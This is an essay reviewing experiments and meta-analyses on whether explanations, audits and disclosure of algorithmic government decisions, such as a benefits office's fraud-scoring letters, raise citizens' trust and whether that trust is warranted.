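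People who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, based on 4,589 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explained advice would outscore someone without help about 64% of the time. But this difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. When Haag compared explained advice with the same kind of advice unexplained, using 7,706 participants, the difference shrank to 0.09. Someone with an explanation would then score higher about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

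Even that may be an overestimate, because in the studies with a low risk of bias the difference was 0.05 and could easily have been due to chance. Haag also found no reliable difference between feature contributions, counterfactuals and explanations that use similar cases.

These averages combine tasks with quite different results, and accuracy is not the only reason to give an explanation. The participants were also more like caseworkers than claimants, since they were making a decision with the AI's help, whereas a claimant has received a decision and has to work out whether to contest it. Still, an office that plans to give its caseworkers explanations should not assume that these will help them catch more of the system's mistakes.

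### Measuring warranted trust

To measure warranted trust, the office needs to show people both right and wrong decisions and record how often they accept each. Suppose readers who get no reasons accept 60% of both kinds, and the office then tries two new letters on similar groups. The table also includes two of the FCA's groups, with averages calculated from its results.

| Readers | Accept right decisions | Accept wrong decisions | Gap |
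|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons (invented) | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Letter A (invented) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Letter B (invented) | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Belton and colleagues: data only | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
| Belton and colleagues: combined with rule | 95% | 39% | 56 points |

Letter A has made people more trusting but hasn't taught them which decisions to trust. Half the decisions are right and half are wrong, and readers of letter A judge 50% of them correctly, as they would by guessing. Readers of letter B judge 70% correctly. But they still accept 60% of decisions on average, so an office that measured only overall trust would think letter B had no effect and would choose letter A.

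In the FCA experiment, adding the logic and the rule made people trust the algorithm more only when it was wrong. Acceptance of wrong decisions rose from 27% to 39%, while acceptance of right ones stayed at 95%.

To run such a test, the benefits office could invent case files and letters. Some files would be correct, and others would contain a mistake, like a lost form recorded as late or an address that belonged to another tenant. Participants would need to see the kind of papers a real claimant has at home, such as proof of postage, to have a fair chance of finding the mistakes. The office should recruit people similar to its claimants, including some who struggle with official letters, and randomly give each person the hurried letter, the better letter or a notice with no reasons.

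It should then ask readers what they would do, not only whether they accept the decision. A reader who challenges the lost form but sends in her tax return has noticed that something is wrong without understanding what. The office can run each proposed correction through the formula and count how many would stop the investigation. Questions about confidence are worth including for comparison, though the FCA results show why they can't replace the other questions.

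The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. The FCA planned for 2,215 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong decisions that people accept, if each person judged one case.

Deciding what counts as wrong is harder when the records are accurate but the rule itself may be bad. Belton and colleagues used their own predictions of who would miss a payment as the standard. The benefits office has no similar standard for whether a change of address should count against anyone. It could still include accurate files in the test and record how many readers object to the rule, without marking either answer as correct.

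## Do explanations raise citizens' trust? The experiments

Few researchers have tested explanations the way the benefits office would need to, by showing people right and wrong decisions and counting which ones they accept. Most have tested the simpler question of whether people who get an explanation trust the system, or the authority that uses it, more than people who get none. They usually do, but the gain varies a great deal, and sentences that explain nothing can produce part of it.

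In most of the experiments, participants read about an invented decision, and the researchers randomly vary the information that accompanies it. Everyone then answers the same questions. Since only chance decides who reads which version, a clear difference between the groups' average answers must come from the wording.

### Access to the algorithm, or a reason

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared two things a government might offer: access to the algorithm, so that outsiders can inspect it, and an explanation of its decision. In one of his two cases, the authorities refuse a visa to someone who has visited a "suspect country", and officials have little freedom of judgment. In the other, an algorithm helps officials decide when to search a house for evidence of welfare fraud, and they have much more freedom.

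*State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), a research review from Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and campaign groups, reports that the 897 participants were representative of the Dutch population. Explanation raised trust more than access did. It made the algorithm seem more trustworthy in both the visa and fraud cases, while access did so only in the fraud case. Some of this gain extended to the official who used the algorithm.

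Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to foster trust, but his experiment was a limited test of access. The Open Government Partnership points out that participants in such scenarios usually imagine having access or an explanation and do not examine any code. Access is also only the first step in building trust through oversight. Citizens who have it still don't know whether a competent auditor has examined the algorithm and could stop its use.

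*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access mattered too. The effects were larger where officials had more freedom of judgment. FORRT's page on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, part of a catalogue of replication attempts, records the outcome as "mixed". That is fair, although the finding that explanation raises trust, which matters most to a letter-writer, held. Two studies are too few to establish that culture explains the difference over access.

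An American experiment by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, summarised by Open Government Partnership, tested how failures in government algorithms affect trust. The researchers recruited 1,460 adults online in 2019 and had them read about algorithms that predicted risks to children or the risk that a defendant would miss a trial. Some participants read that the system was biased, others that the public could not understand it, and others that it replaced human contact. Compared with people who read about no such failure, those who read about the opaque system trusted the government less, supported its actions less and thought worse of its services. Bias did more damage than opacity on every measure. Even if it cared only about trust, a benefits office with a biased formula might therefore gain more by fixing the bias than by explaining the formula well.

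### Does the kind of explanation matter?

The Dutch police have an online tool that advises people who want to report fraud, such as a fake web shop. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of it and ran two experiments with representative samples. According to an earlier summary of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* by Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, participants used the tool to report a fraud and all received the same recommendation. The researchers varied the explanation that followed. They recorded whether participants then chose to file the report, as well as their answers to a questionnaire.

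The first experiment, with 717 people, tested explanations of how the algorithm worked, why it had made its recommendation, or both. Each raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The earlier summary describes the increase as "major" and the differences between the three kinds as limited. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the result they wanted. These had a further effect on trust, which the summary describes as limited but real.

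Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* quotes Nieuwenhuizen as saying that, in the project's first study, giving a reason for the specific decision had a substantial effect on trust, while information about the procedure had only a small one. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the kind of explanation made little difference. The journal article is the better guide to the final analysis, but an office choosing between the two kinds of explanation has some reason to prefer the specific one.

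When Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the tool's messages for the police, she also gave a reason in each message that advised someone not to file a report, such as that the police had listed the shop as trustworthy or that the buyer had not waited long enough for the goods. Before the change, 72% of the people who received this advice from the real tool filed a report anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% of those who read a specific reason did so.

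The large difference between the two percentages may not be due to the reason alone, because they come from different groups of people. The 72% were people who believed that a real shop had cheated them, while the participants in the experiment had lost nothing and so gave up nothing by taking the advice. Measuring the effect of the reason alone would require comparing the 9.4% with the percentage among participants who used the same mock tool but read no reason. Nieuwenhuizen said it remained to be seen whether the effect would be as large in practice.

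Following the advice is also good only if the advice is right. Because everyone received the same recommendation, the experiments could not show whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad. If a dishonest shop were on the police's list of trustworthy ones, a persuasive message would stop a victim from reporting a crime.

Nieuwenhuizen and her colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. To test this, researchers need a placebo explanation, a sentence that looks like a reason but gives no information about the decision.

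### Five letters about a daycare place

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) included one. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each read about three applications in random order: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's course in psychology.

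Participants then saw the authority's decision, with either one of four kinds of reason or none. Half saw a decision signed by an official, and the rest read that it was fully automated. This made ten groups of just over 400 people each.

After each case, participants rated the fairness of the decision and the way the authority had treated the applicant, both on a seven-point scale. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table paraphrases the daycare letters and shows how many points each kind of reason added across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

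| Kind of reason | What the mother's letter told her | Gain, automated decision | Gain, human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | There is no place for your child | – | – |
| Placebo | We allocate places under the applicable regulations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on capacity at the centres parents choose, so that care is close to home and starts on time | 0.48 | 0.34 |
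| Counterfactual | The rule, and that you could have had an offer if you had considered centres further away | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Causal | The rule, and that the centres you chose have no bilingual places free | 1.22 | 0.82 |

Specific reasons raised fairness ratings far more than general ones did, especially for automated decisions. When people got no reason, a placebo explanation or an abstract rule, they rated human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer than automated ones. With a specific reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The gap remained clear in the daycare case but was too small to distinguish from chance in the other two.

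Perhaps the most useful comparison for an office is across the columns, between an automated decision with a reason and a human decision without one. When neither decision came with a reason, people rated the human one about 0.6 points fairer. Adding a causal reason to the automated decision raised its rating by about twice as much. On these figures, an automated decision with a specific reason seems fairer to people than a human decision with none. An office worried about whether its scoring program seems fair would do better to explain each result than to have a caseworker sign letters she has not read.

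Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but not in every case. In the daycare case, the causal reason gained 1.46 points and the counterfactual 1.06, averaged over human and automated decisions. Perhaps some readers took the remark about centres further away as a criticism of the mother. That would fit Pamuk's objection that advice of this kind presents the outcome as the person's own failing. The experiment did not test this interpretation, however, and in the refugee case the counterfactual scored slightly higher. Henning and Langenbach also cite a study by Warren and colleagues about legal limits for drivers, in which counterfactual reasons earned more trust than causal ones.

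All these gains are in perceived fairness. Nobody asked the participants how much they would trust the authority or whether they would rely on its next decision. Procedural-justice theory predicts that people who find a procedure fair will have more confidence in the authority behind it, so an effect on trust is plausible. But the experiments did not test this link, and the 1.22-point gain in fairness cannot be treated as an equal gain in trust.

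### What an empty sentence can do

The placebo explanation produced about a quarter of the gain from a causal reason when the decision was automated, and nearly half when a human made it. Experiments that compare an explanation with no explanation therefore tend to overstate the effect of its content, because almost any official-sounding sentence would produce part of that effect. The police experiments may have this problem, since even quite different kinds of explanation had similar effects.

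Subtracting the placebo's effect gives a better estimate of what the content adds. For automated decisions, the causal reason still adds 0.92 points and the counterfactual 0.80, but the abstract rule adds only 0.18. So people were responding to much more than the courtesy of being given an explanation. At the benefits office, "We selected your claim under the rules for checking claims" might make the letter seem slightly fairer. Naming the late report and the move should help more.

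The figure of a quarter doesn't hold in every case, though. When a human decided the asylum seeker's request, the placebo made no detectable difference. When a human decided the university application, it did about as well as the specific reasons and better than the abstract rule. Henning and Langenbach note that the placebo sentence might also reassure readers that the authority had not acted arbitrarily. But public authorities have to follow the regulations anyway, so the applicant still learns nothing about her case from that sentence.

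The idea of testing placebos comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people were more willing to grant a request if it came with a justification, even one that gave no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this with a prototype program that recommended food. They gave thirty people in a laboratory no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation, and found that the placebo could produce similar levels of trust to the real explanation. But with about ten people in each group, an experiment will more often than not miss even a large difference. The German experiment is over a hundred times larger and did find a difference, so it deserves far more weight.

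Bad explanations can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI system's prediction to help them. Some also saw a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which the researchers call bogus. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group that saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, which may have protected them, but a claimant has no comparable intuition about how many points a change of address should carry.

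When an output is wrong, even an explanation that contains clues to the mistake may not help. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm. For three of the applicants, the algorithm's suitability score was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English, had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the chart was wrong in the same direction. In one case it showed an above-average grade greatly lowering the score, a mistake participants could have noticed by looking at the CV.

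The chart did the opposite of what the researchers intended. It made little difference to people's ratings when the scores were right, but when the scores were wrong, the ratings of people who saw the chart stayed closer to them. These people also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 without the chart. Credit applicants in the FCA experiment likewise became worse at noticing bad decisions when they learned how the algorithm worked.

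Hunsicker's participants, like those in Haag's review, were closer to caseworkers than to claimants, and results for such people don't transfer directly to citizens. For example, *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, found that explanations did not affect how much Dutch police officers trusted an AI system's recommendations. Officers can judge the advice against their training and experience, while a citizen may have only the explanation to go on.

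### Can too much detail undo the gain?

Even if specific reasons work better than vague ones, telling people everything may reduce their trust. The evidence usually cited for this is an experiment that René Kizilcec published in 2016, about students who assessed one another's work. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the grading system less. Some explanation of how it worked restored their trust, but too much information eroded it again. Henning and Langenbach cite the result as evidence that explanations can be too many, too long or too complicated.

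Later experiments don't settle whether this holds in general. In the Dutch police study, people who read about both the procedure and the reason did not respond very differently from those who read about only one of them. The German participants found decisions fairer as the letters became more informative. Bitzer, Wiener and Morana found a similar effect in a small German experiment with 116 people, which Open Government Partnership describes. They showed participants screens from an invented COVID-19 contact-tracing app, and people trusted the app more when it disclosed more about itself.

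These results don't contradict Kizilcec, because a letter of three or four sentences is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. To test his finding properly, researchers would have to keep adding detail until trust stopped rising, for people who had just had bad news. The evidence for a turning point therefore still comes largely from one experiment in one setting. The possibility of a turning point is a good reason to test a long letter before sending it, but an office can't tell from this evidence how much detail is too much.

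The finding about expectations may matter more to the benefits office. Almost everyone who opens its letter is unpleasantly surprised, and in Kizilcec's study it was the disappointed students whose trust was at stake. People who calmly read about someone else's refusal may not respond as these readers do.

### Ninety studies and a correlation of 0.2

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things do not rise or fall together. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability were associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust.

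The results also varied widely around the average. The researchers estimate that 78% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread they report implies that the correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting, so an office could not use the average to predict how its own claimants would react to a letter.

Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis cannot show that explanations cause trust, because it reports a single correlation for all 90 studies and does not separate those that assigned explanations at random. In a survey, people who already trust a system may describe it as easy to understand. A company with money and skilled designers may also build a system that people both understand and trust. Atf and Lewis nevertheless write that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", a claim that the randomised experiments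 support better than the meta-analysis does.

The paper's reporting also has problems. It gives two different test statistics, 17.1 and 7.7, for apparently the same result. It calls the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, though the scale it quotes classes anything below 0.3 as weak. It also says that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, but doesn't make clear how these produced a correlation. These problems don't suggest that the true link is large or negative, but they are reason not to trust the reported correlation to three decimal places.

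The search covered computer science, so it may well have missed experiments published in public-administration journals, like Grimmelikhuijsen's. Most of the 90 studies are probably better evidence about people who use AI than about people affected by a government's use of it.

Other influences on trust can easily outweigh explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a platform that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it did little to change their experience or whether they meant to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company. A benefits office also already has a reputation, and one good letter may not change it much.

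### When the decision is real

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect of explanations on trust depends heavily on the setting. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems drawn from finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. The study tested whether adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made a system more acceptable.

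The explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems take decisions, though concerns about privacy persisted. Most of the gain came through better attitudes towards the systems, and less of it through changed beliefs about them. This is slightly surprising if explanations work by informing people, since one would expect information to act mainly on beliefs. But the researchers randomised only the explanation, not people's attitudes or beliefs, so their account of how it worked is less certain than the gain itself.

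These explanations described systems in general and gave no reasons for individual decisions, so they resemble the benefits office's web page more than its letter. If the effect carries over, a clear page about the scoring program might slightly increase support for using it without removing objections to the data it collects.

The other experiment took place on the website of a leading French robo-advisor, a company whose software recommends investments to its clients. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, showed randomly chosen clients charts explaining their recommended level of risk, while other clients saw the usual screens. The researchers recorded what the clients did rather than asking how they felt.

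The charts did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation or increase their use of the platform. Some desktop users who had already chosen safer investments than the software advised seemed to move further from its advice, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how experienced the users were. People on phones and first-time users accepted the recommendation more often than others, with or without the charts. The device and the person's experience seemed to matter more than the explanation.

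Explanations may still work when money is involved. People who sign up with a robo-advisor already trust an algorithm to some extent, so there may have been little room for their trust to grow. They could also change the recommendation, whereas the German mother could only accept or resent her letter. And if a client learns why the software classified her as adventurous and rightly decides that it was wrong, the explanation has worked even though she rejects the advice.

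Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which people faced real consequences from their choice, and it found no general gain. The most positive results come from imagined cases. Jacovi and his colleagues argue that there is no trust to measure where people risk nothing. On that view, someone who reads about an invented visa refusal and reports trust is predicting how she would feel, and people may predict this badly.

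Nearly all the studies also measure a first reaction, with participants reading a letter and answering questions within minutes. A benefits claimant has weeks to phone the office, send in proof of postage and wait for an answer. A placebo explanation that soothes her at first could well annoy her later, when she finds that it gives her nothing to check. A specific reason may also become more valuable to her over time, because she can use it. A single questionnaire on the first day would not detect either change.

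### Testing whether the truth of a reason matters

A placebo group lets researchers measure the effect of a reason's content, but not of its truth. In the German experiment, the mother's letter gave a lack of places as the reason, and participants could not check whether this was true. If the centres had in fact had room, participants would have read the same letter and given it the same rating. The 1.22 points therefore measure how much a specific reason raises the rating when people assume it is true.

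The benefits office could add the missing comparison to its own test by randomly showing each participant one of five letters addressed to the claimant with 65 points.

| Letter | Reason it gives | Can the reader tell whether the reason is true? |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | None | – |
| Placebo | We selected your claim under the rules for checking claims | Yes, but it says nothing about her case |
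| True | You reported income late and changed address, and we would not have checked your claim without both | The facts, yes; their effect on the score, no |
| False fact | The same, but with a move to an address where she has never lived | Yes, because her rental agreement contradicts it |
| False cause | You are self-employed | No, because she really is self-employed |

If the true letter raised trust and the letter with the false address lowered it, the office would have evidence that people checked the facts and adjusted their trust accordingly. If both letters raised trust equally, the increase would come from how specific they sounded.

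Participants had no way to tell that the cause in the false letter was wrong, so trusting it as much as the true letter would not have been careless. The office should therefore expect the false letter to be rated as trustworthy, and should not treat a high trust rating as a sign that its letters are accurate.

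## Does openness to oversight raise citizens' trust?

A benefits claimant who can't tell whether the reason she was given is true depends on someone else to check it. If Knowles and Richards are right, she might trust the benefits office because an auditor can examine its formula, even though she will never see the formula or meet the auditor. Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment on access to algorithms and its Chinese replication gave mixed support for this idea. Other researchers have tested parts of it by telling people about a right to information, a set of safeguards or a human decision-maker, or by describing a system that nobody can inspect.

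### A right that few people use

People may trust a government more because they could look at its records, even if they never do and might dislike what they found. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) calls this latent transparency. Similarly, diners may trust a restaurant more because it has an open kitchen, even if they never watch the cooking.

People can value rights they don't use. The Center for Public Interest Communications' *Most Americans Support Freedom of Information. Almost None Have Ever Used It* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 American adults. They strongly supported the right to see government information, but most had never tried to get any.

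People seem able to value a right without trusting the government that grants it. In the two latent transparency experiments, some American adults read general information about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, or about the existence of open government data. Awareness of freedom-of-information rights made no difference to trust in government agencies or was linked to slightly lower trust, although the researchers had expected both kinds of information to raise it. Perhaps reading about a law that forces agencies to release records reminds people that the agencies might prefer to withhold them.

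These experiments concerned government records in general, not algorithms. But their results fit the wider research. Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) reviewed that research and concluded that transparency does not necessarily increase trust in government. Like the experiments on access to algorithms, these experiments tested only the first step of the route through oversight.

### Watching a regulator decide

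Knowles and Richards recommend that authorities let the public see them enforcing the rules. A Dutch experiment outside AI comes close to testing this. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*) surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 adults about the regulators of education, health care and financial markets. One group read only general information about a regulator. The others also read about its decision on whether to punish a rule-breaker or be lenient, and some learned how or why the regulator had made that decision.

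Information about decisions raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Explaining the reasons for a decision had a stronger effect than other kinds of information, but only for the education inspectorate. So learning about an overseer's decisions can raise people's trust in it, though not every overseer will benefit.

The experiment measured trust in the regulators, not in the schools or hospitals they regulate. For oversight to raise trust in the benefits office, the claimant would have to extend her trust in the auditor to the office itself. If the auditor found a serious fault, she might think highly of the auditor but less of the office that had let it happen.

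### Promises of ethical AI

Governments describe their safeguards more often than they show an overseer using them. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested such descriptions in two Belgian survey experiments. All participants read about three federal AI projects that would spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and track crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear why a program made a decision.

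The researchers then randomly varied which reassurances people read. In the first experiment, which had 12 groups, some people read that independent data lawyers would supervise the projects. Some also read that the government must make its AI's decisions completely explainable and may use AI to detect major fraud but not citizens' minor mistakes. Other messages said where the data came from. The second experiment had eight groups and tested promises of human involvement, checks for discrimination and secure data storage.

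None of this made much difference. Messages about fairness and secure storage may have raised trust slightly in the second experiment, but the result was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their trust far better. Those who worried about privacy, or who said they belonged to a group that faces discrimination, trusted the projects less.

Participants' comments help explain why a paragraph of reassurance achieved so little. One wrote that automatic processes often make people "guilty until proven innocent", and described losing benefits because a computer had swapped one of their dates with their mother's. Someone with that experience has little reason to believe a new promise about a different system. In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues found that campaign groups similarly judged new projects by what they knew of past failures and paid little attention to each project's safeguards.

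The messages were also promises, and no participant read that the lawyers had examined the tax system, found a fault and made the government correct it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a page about ethical principles is unlikely to raise trust quickly, but weaker evidence about the effect of oversight that people can see working.

Kleizen and colleagues suggest that safeguards may help in the long run by preventing the breaches that destroy trust. A survey experiment would miss this benefit because it can't measure how much trust a prevented breach would have destroyed.

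Letting people choose what data to share may raise trust more than telling them they have control. *Is everything under control?* describes another Belgian experiment, about a platform on which public bodies would exchange citizens' data. Some participants read that they would have control over their data, some chose which types to share in an exercise, and some did both. Those who did both reported relatively high trust and support, but also relatively high concern, perhaps because choosing what to share reminded them how much data the government holds.

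The combination helped most among people who started with little trust in government. A benefits office could offer something comparable by letting claimants see and correct the three facts that go into their score. This would not suit all data, because an office can't reasonably let people choose whether it knows their form was late.

### A person in the process

Human involvement is another common safeguard, and people do care about it when they judge a specific procedure. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) recruited 1,598 Americans online for *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. Each read about three decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which applicants a school should admit, and where refugees should live. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four procedures for all three decisions and asked them to rate its fairness on a seven-point scale.

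| Procedure | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An official always makes their own analysis as well as using the computer's | 5.20 |
| An official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| An official usually relies on the computer and only sometimes makes their own analysis | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and no official can overrule it | 4.64 |

The difference between the ratings for the two middle procedures could have been due to chance. People therefore seemed willing to accept an official who mostly followed the computer, but they preferred one who always checked, largely because they believed the combination would be more accurate. Their dislike of leaving everything to the computer remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy, so it had another source.

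All four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, and the highest and lowest differed by only about half a point. The participants were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The study measured perceived fairness, so it can't show how much trust a human check would add.

An official who reviews each score is also a different safeguard from an auditor who examines the whole system. The official works for the office and sees one case at a time, so she might notice a missing form, but not that the system flags honest people in Group Y three times as often. The participants could not verify that a person checked the scores, so a benefits office that falsely wrote "A person is always involved" would probably have earned the same rating.

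### Systems that nobody can examine

Closing a system to scrutiny may affect trust more than opening it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK, having registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Each person read about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, and saw one of five descriptions, chosen at random, for each.

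In one description, people did the work, with delays and mistakes. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three included the same benefits, but each added a serious problem: the state had lost the expertise to manage without AI, citizens could hardly challenge a decision, or nobody could find out how the system worked because its developer refused to reveal the data and rules behind it.

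After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that control was slipping away, both from 1 to 7.

| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state depends on the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
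| The same, but nobody can examine the system | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Trust was about a point lower when people read that nobody could examine the AI than when they read only about its benefits. It was also lower than trust in human officials, even though the description still promised faster decisions. In the welfare case, this was the only one of the three problems that clearly reduced trust below the level for human officials.

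Wuttke and colleagues interpret their results as a warning that trust may fall as the public learns more about the risks of government AI. But the descriptions presented failures as facts, not just as risks: a developer hiding its rules, or staff unable to correct the system's errors. Losing trust in a government that runs such a system is sensible, and officials who kept quiet about the failures would only preserve trust that the government had not earned.

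The experiment also can't show that opening a system raises trust, because none of its descriptions included AI that outsiders had examined. Nobody knows whether such a description would have scored above 3.71. The description of a closed system also combined several problems. In the welfare version, applicants received rejection letters with generic reasons and critics suspected discrimination, so some of the lost trust may have come from the letters.

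The benefits office could run the missing comparison by giving four groups the same description of its scoring system. The first group would read nothing more. The second would also read that an auditor has the right to inspect the system, the third that the auditor had found a fault and the office had corrected it, and the fourth that the auditor had found a fault and the office had done nothing. If trust rose equally in the last two groups, people would be responding to the mention of an auditor rather than to whether the oversight works.

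### The trust people already have

Citizens may pay more attention to who runs a system than to the system itself. *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,661 Germans, asking each about one of two algorithms. One predicted burglaries so police could patrol the area, and the other predicted skin cancer so doctors could screen the patient.

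The researchers randomly varied how well the algorithm worked. Some people saw versions that caught 5% to 15% of burglaries or cancers, and others saw versions that caught 85% to 95%. Average support for using the algorithm, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only slightly higher for the better versions, rising from 0.60 to 0.63 for policing and from 0.64 to 0.66 for cancer.

Trust in the institutions involved was more clearly linked to support than the algorithm's performance was. Other things being equal, the model predicted that someone with complete trust would score 0.11 to 0.17 higher on support than someone with none. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the contrast with performance, but even a difference of a quarter of the trust scale went with about as much extra support as the difference between a poor algorithm and an excellent one. Unease about technology had a stronger link with support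 than either trust or performance.

The survey randomly varied only the algorithm's performance, so it can't show that trust in the police causes support for police algorithms. Wenzelburger and colleagues did not prompt people to think about performance, and many respondents spent little time on the introduction that explained it. A reader may not know whether catching 10% of burglaries is poor or impressive without a comparison.

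Still, this study comes close to the test for warranted trust that Jacovi and his colleagues proposed, although it measured support rather than trust. Support barely changed with performance, so public acceptance of a formula could depend more on the office's reputation than on how good the formula is. If the public reacts so weakly to performance, its support can't replace an audit.

Larger surveys also connect attitudes to AI with attitudes to government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI they use. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey that asked people whether government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. The figures below are averages across member countries.

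| Expectation | Share who are confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of people were not confident about any of the six, while 22% were confident about at least five. Many people have not made up their minds, as up to a quarter of the answers to each question were neutral or "don't know".

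People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not always more optimistic. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest link to optimism, as Knowles and Richards would expect.

The link could also arise simply because people who think well of the government give favourable answers about both its regulation and its AI, without connecting the two. The survey measured expectations, not views of any particular regulator, so it can't show whether hiring more inspectors would make people more confident.

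### Trust lost by admitting to AI

An office that opens its system to an auditor will also have to tell people that the system exists, and this can lower their trust. In 2025 the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published thirteen experiments on disclosing the use of AI at work, with cases that included professors, supervisors, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who did not.

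The researchers attribute this loss of trust to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because people see the use of AI as a departure from how such work should be done. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so people who expect to be found out do better to disclose it themselves.

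This kind of disclosure gives people a reason to doubt the work but no way to check it. A student who learns that her professor used AI for grading doesn't know whether the grades are accurate, and nobody in the scenario has checked them. Oversight adds someone who can check the grades and have the wrong ones changed. The experiments therefore show that a notice alone may reduce trust, but not what happens when the notice comes with evidence that somebody has inspected the system.

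Most of the cases also involved people who could have done the work themselves, so admitting they used AI may have looked like cutting corners. A claimant, by contrast, may not expect a caseworker to read all 20,000 claims. Either way, the benefits office shouldn't keep its program secret. If the claimant trusts the office only because she believes a caseworker chose her file, her trust rests on a mistake, and the office should accept losing it in order to be honest.

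### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare system that would avoid the failures of Rotterdam's model and the childcare benefits scandal. Its Smart Check program scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. The city later gave journalists access to the model, and in 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account of the project.

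The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose curves people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, compared with 315 in Rotterdam, and left out sex, nationality and age. Officials also avoided facts such as postcodes that might reveal a person's background indirectly.

Despite these precautions, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others when the city tested it. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which reduced the difference in their tests.

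The city also consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits. The council opposed the project. Other critics objected to the error rates and also questioned whether the city should score people at all when they apply for help.

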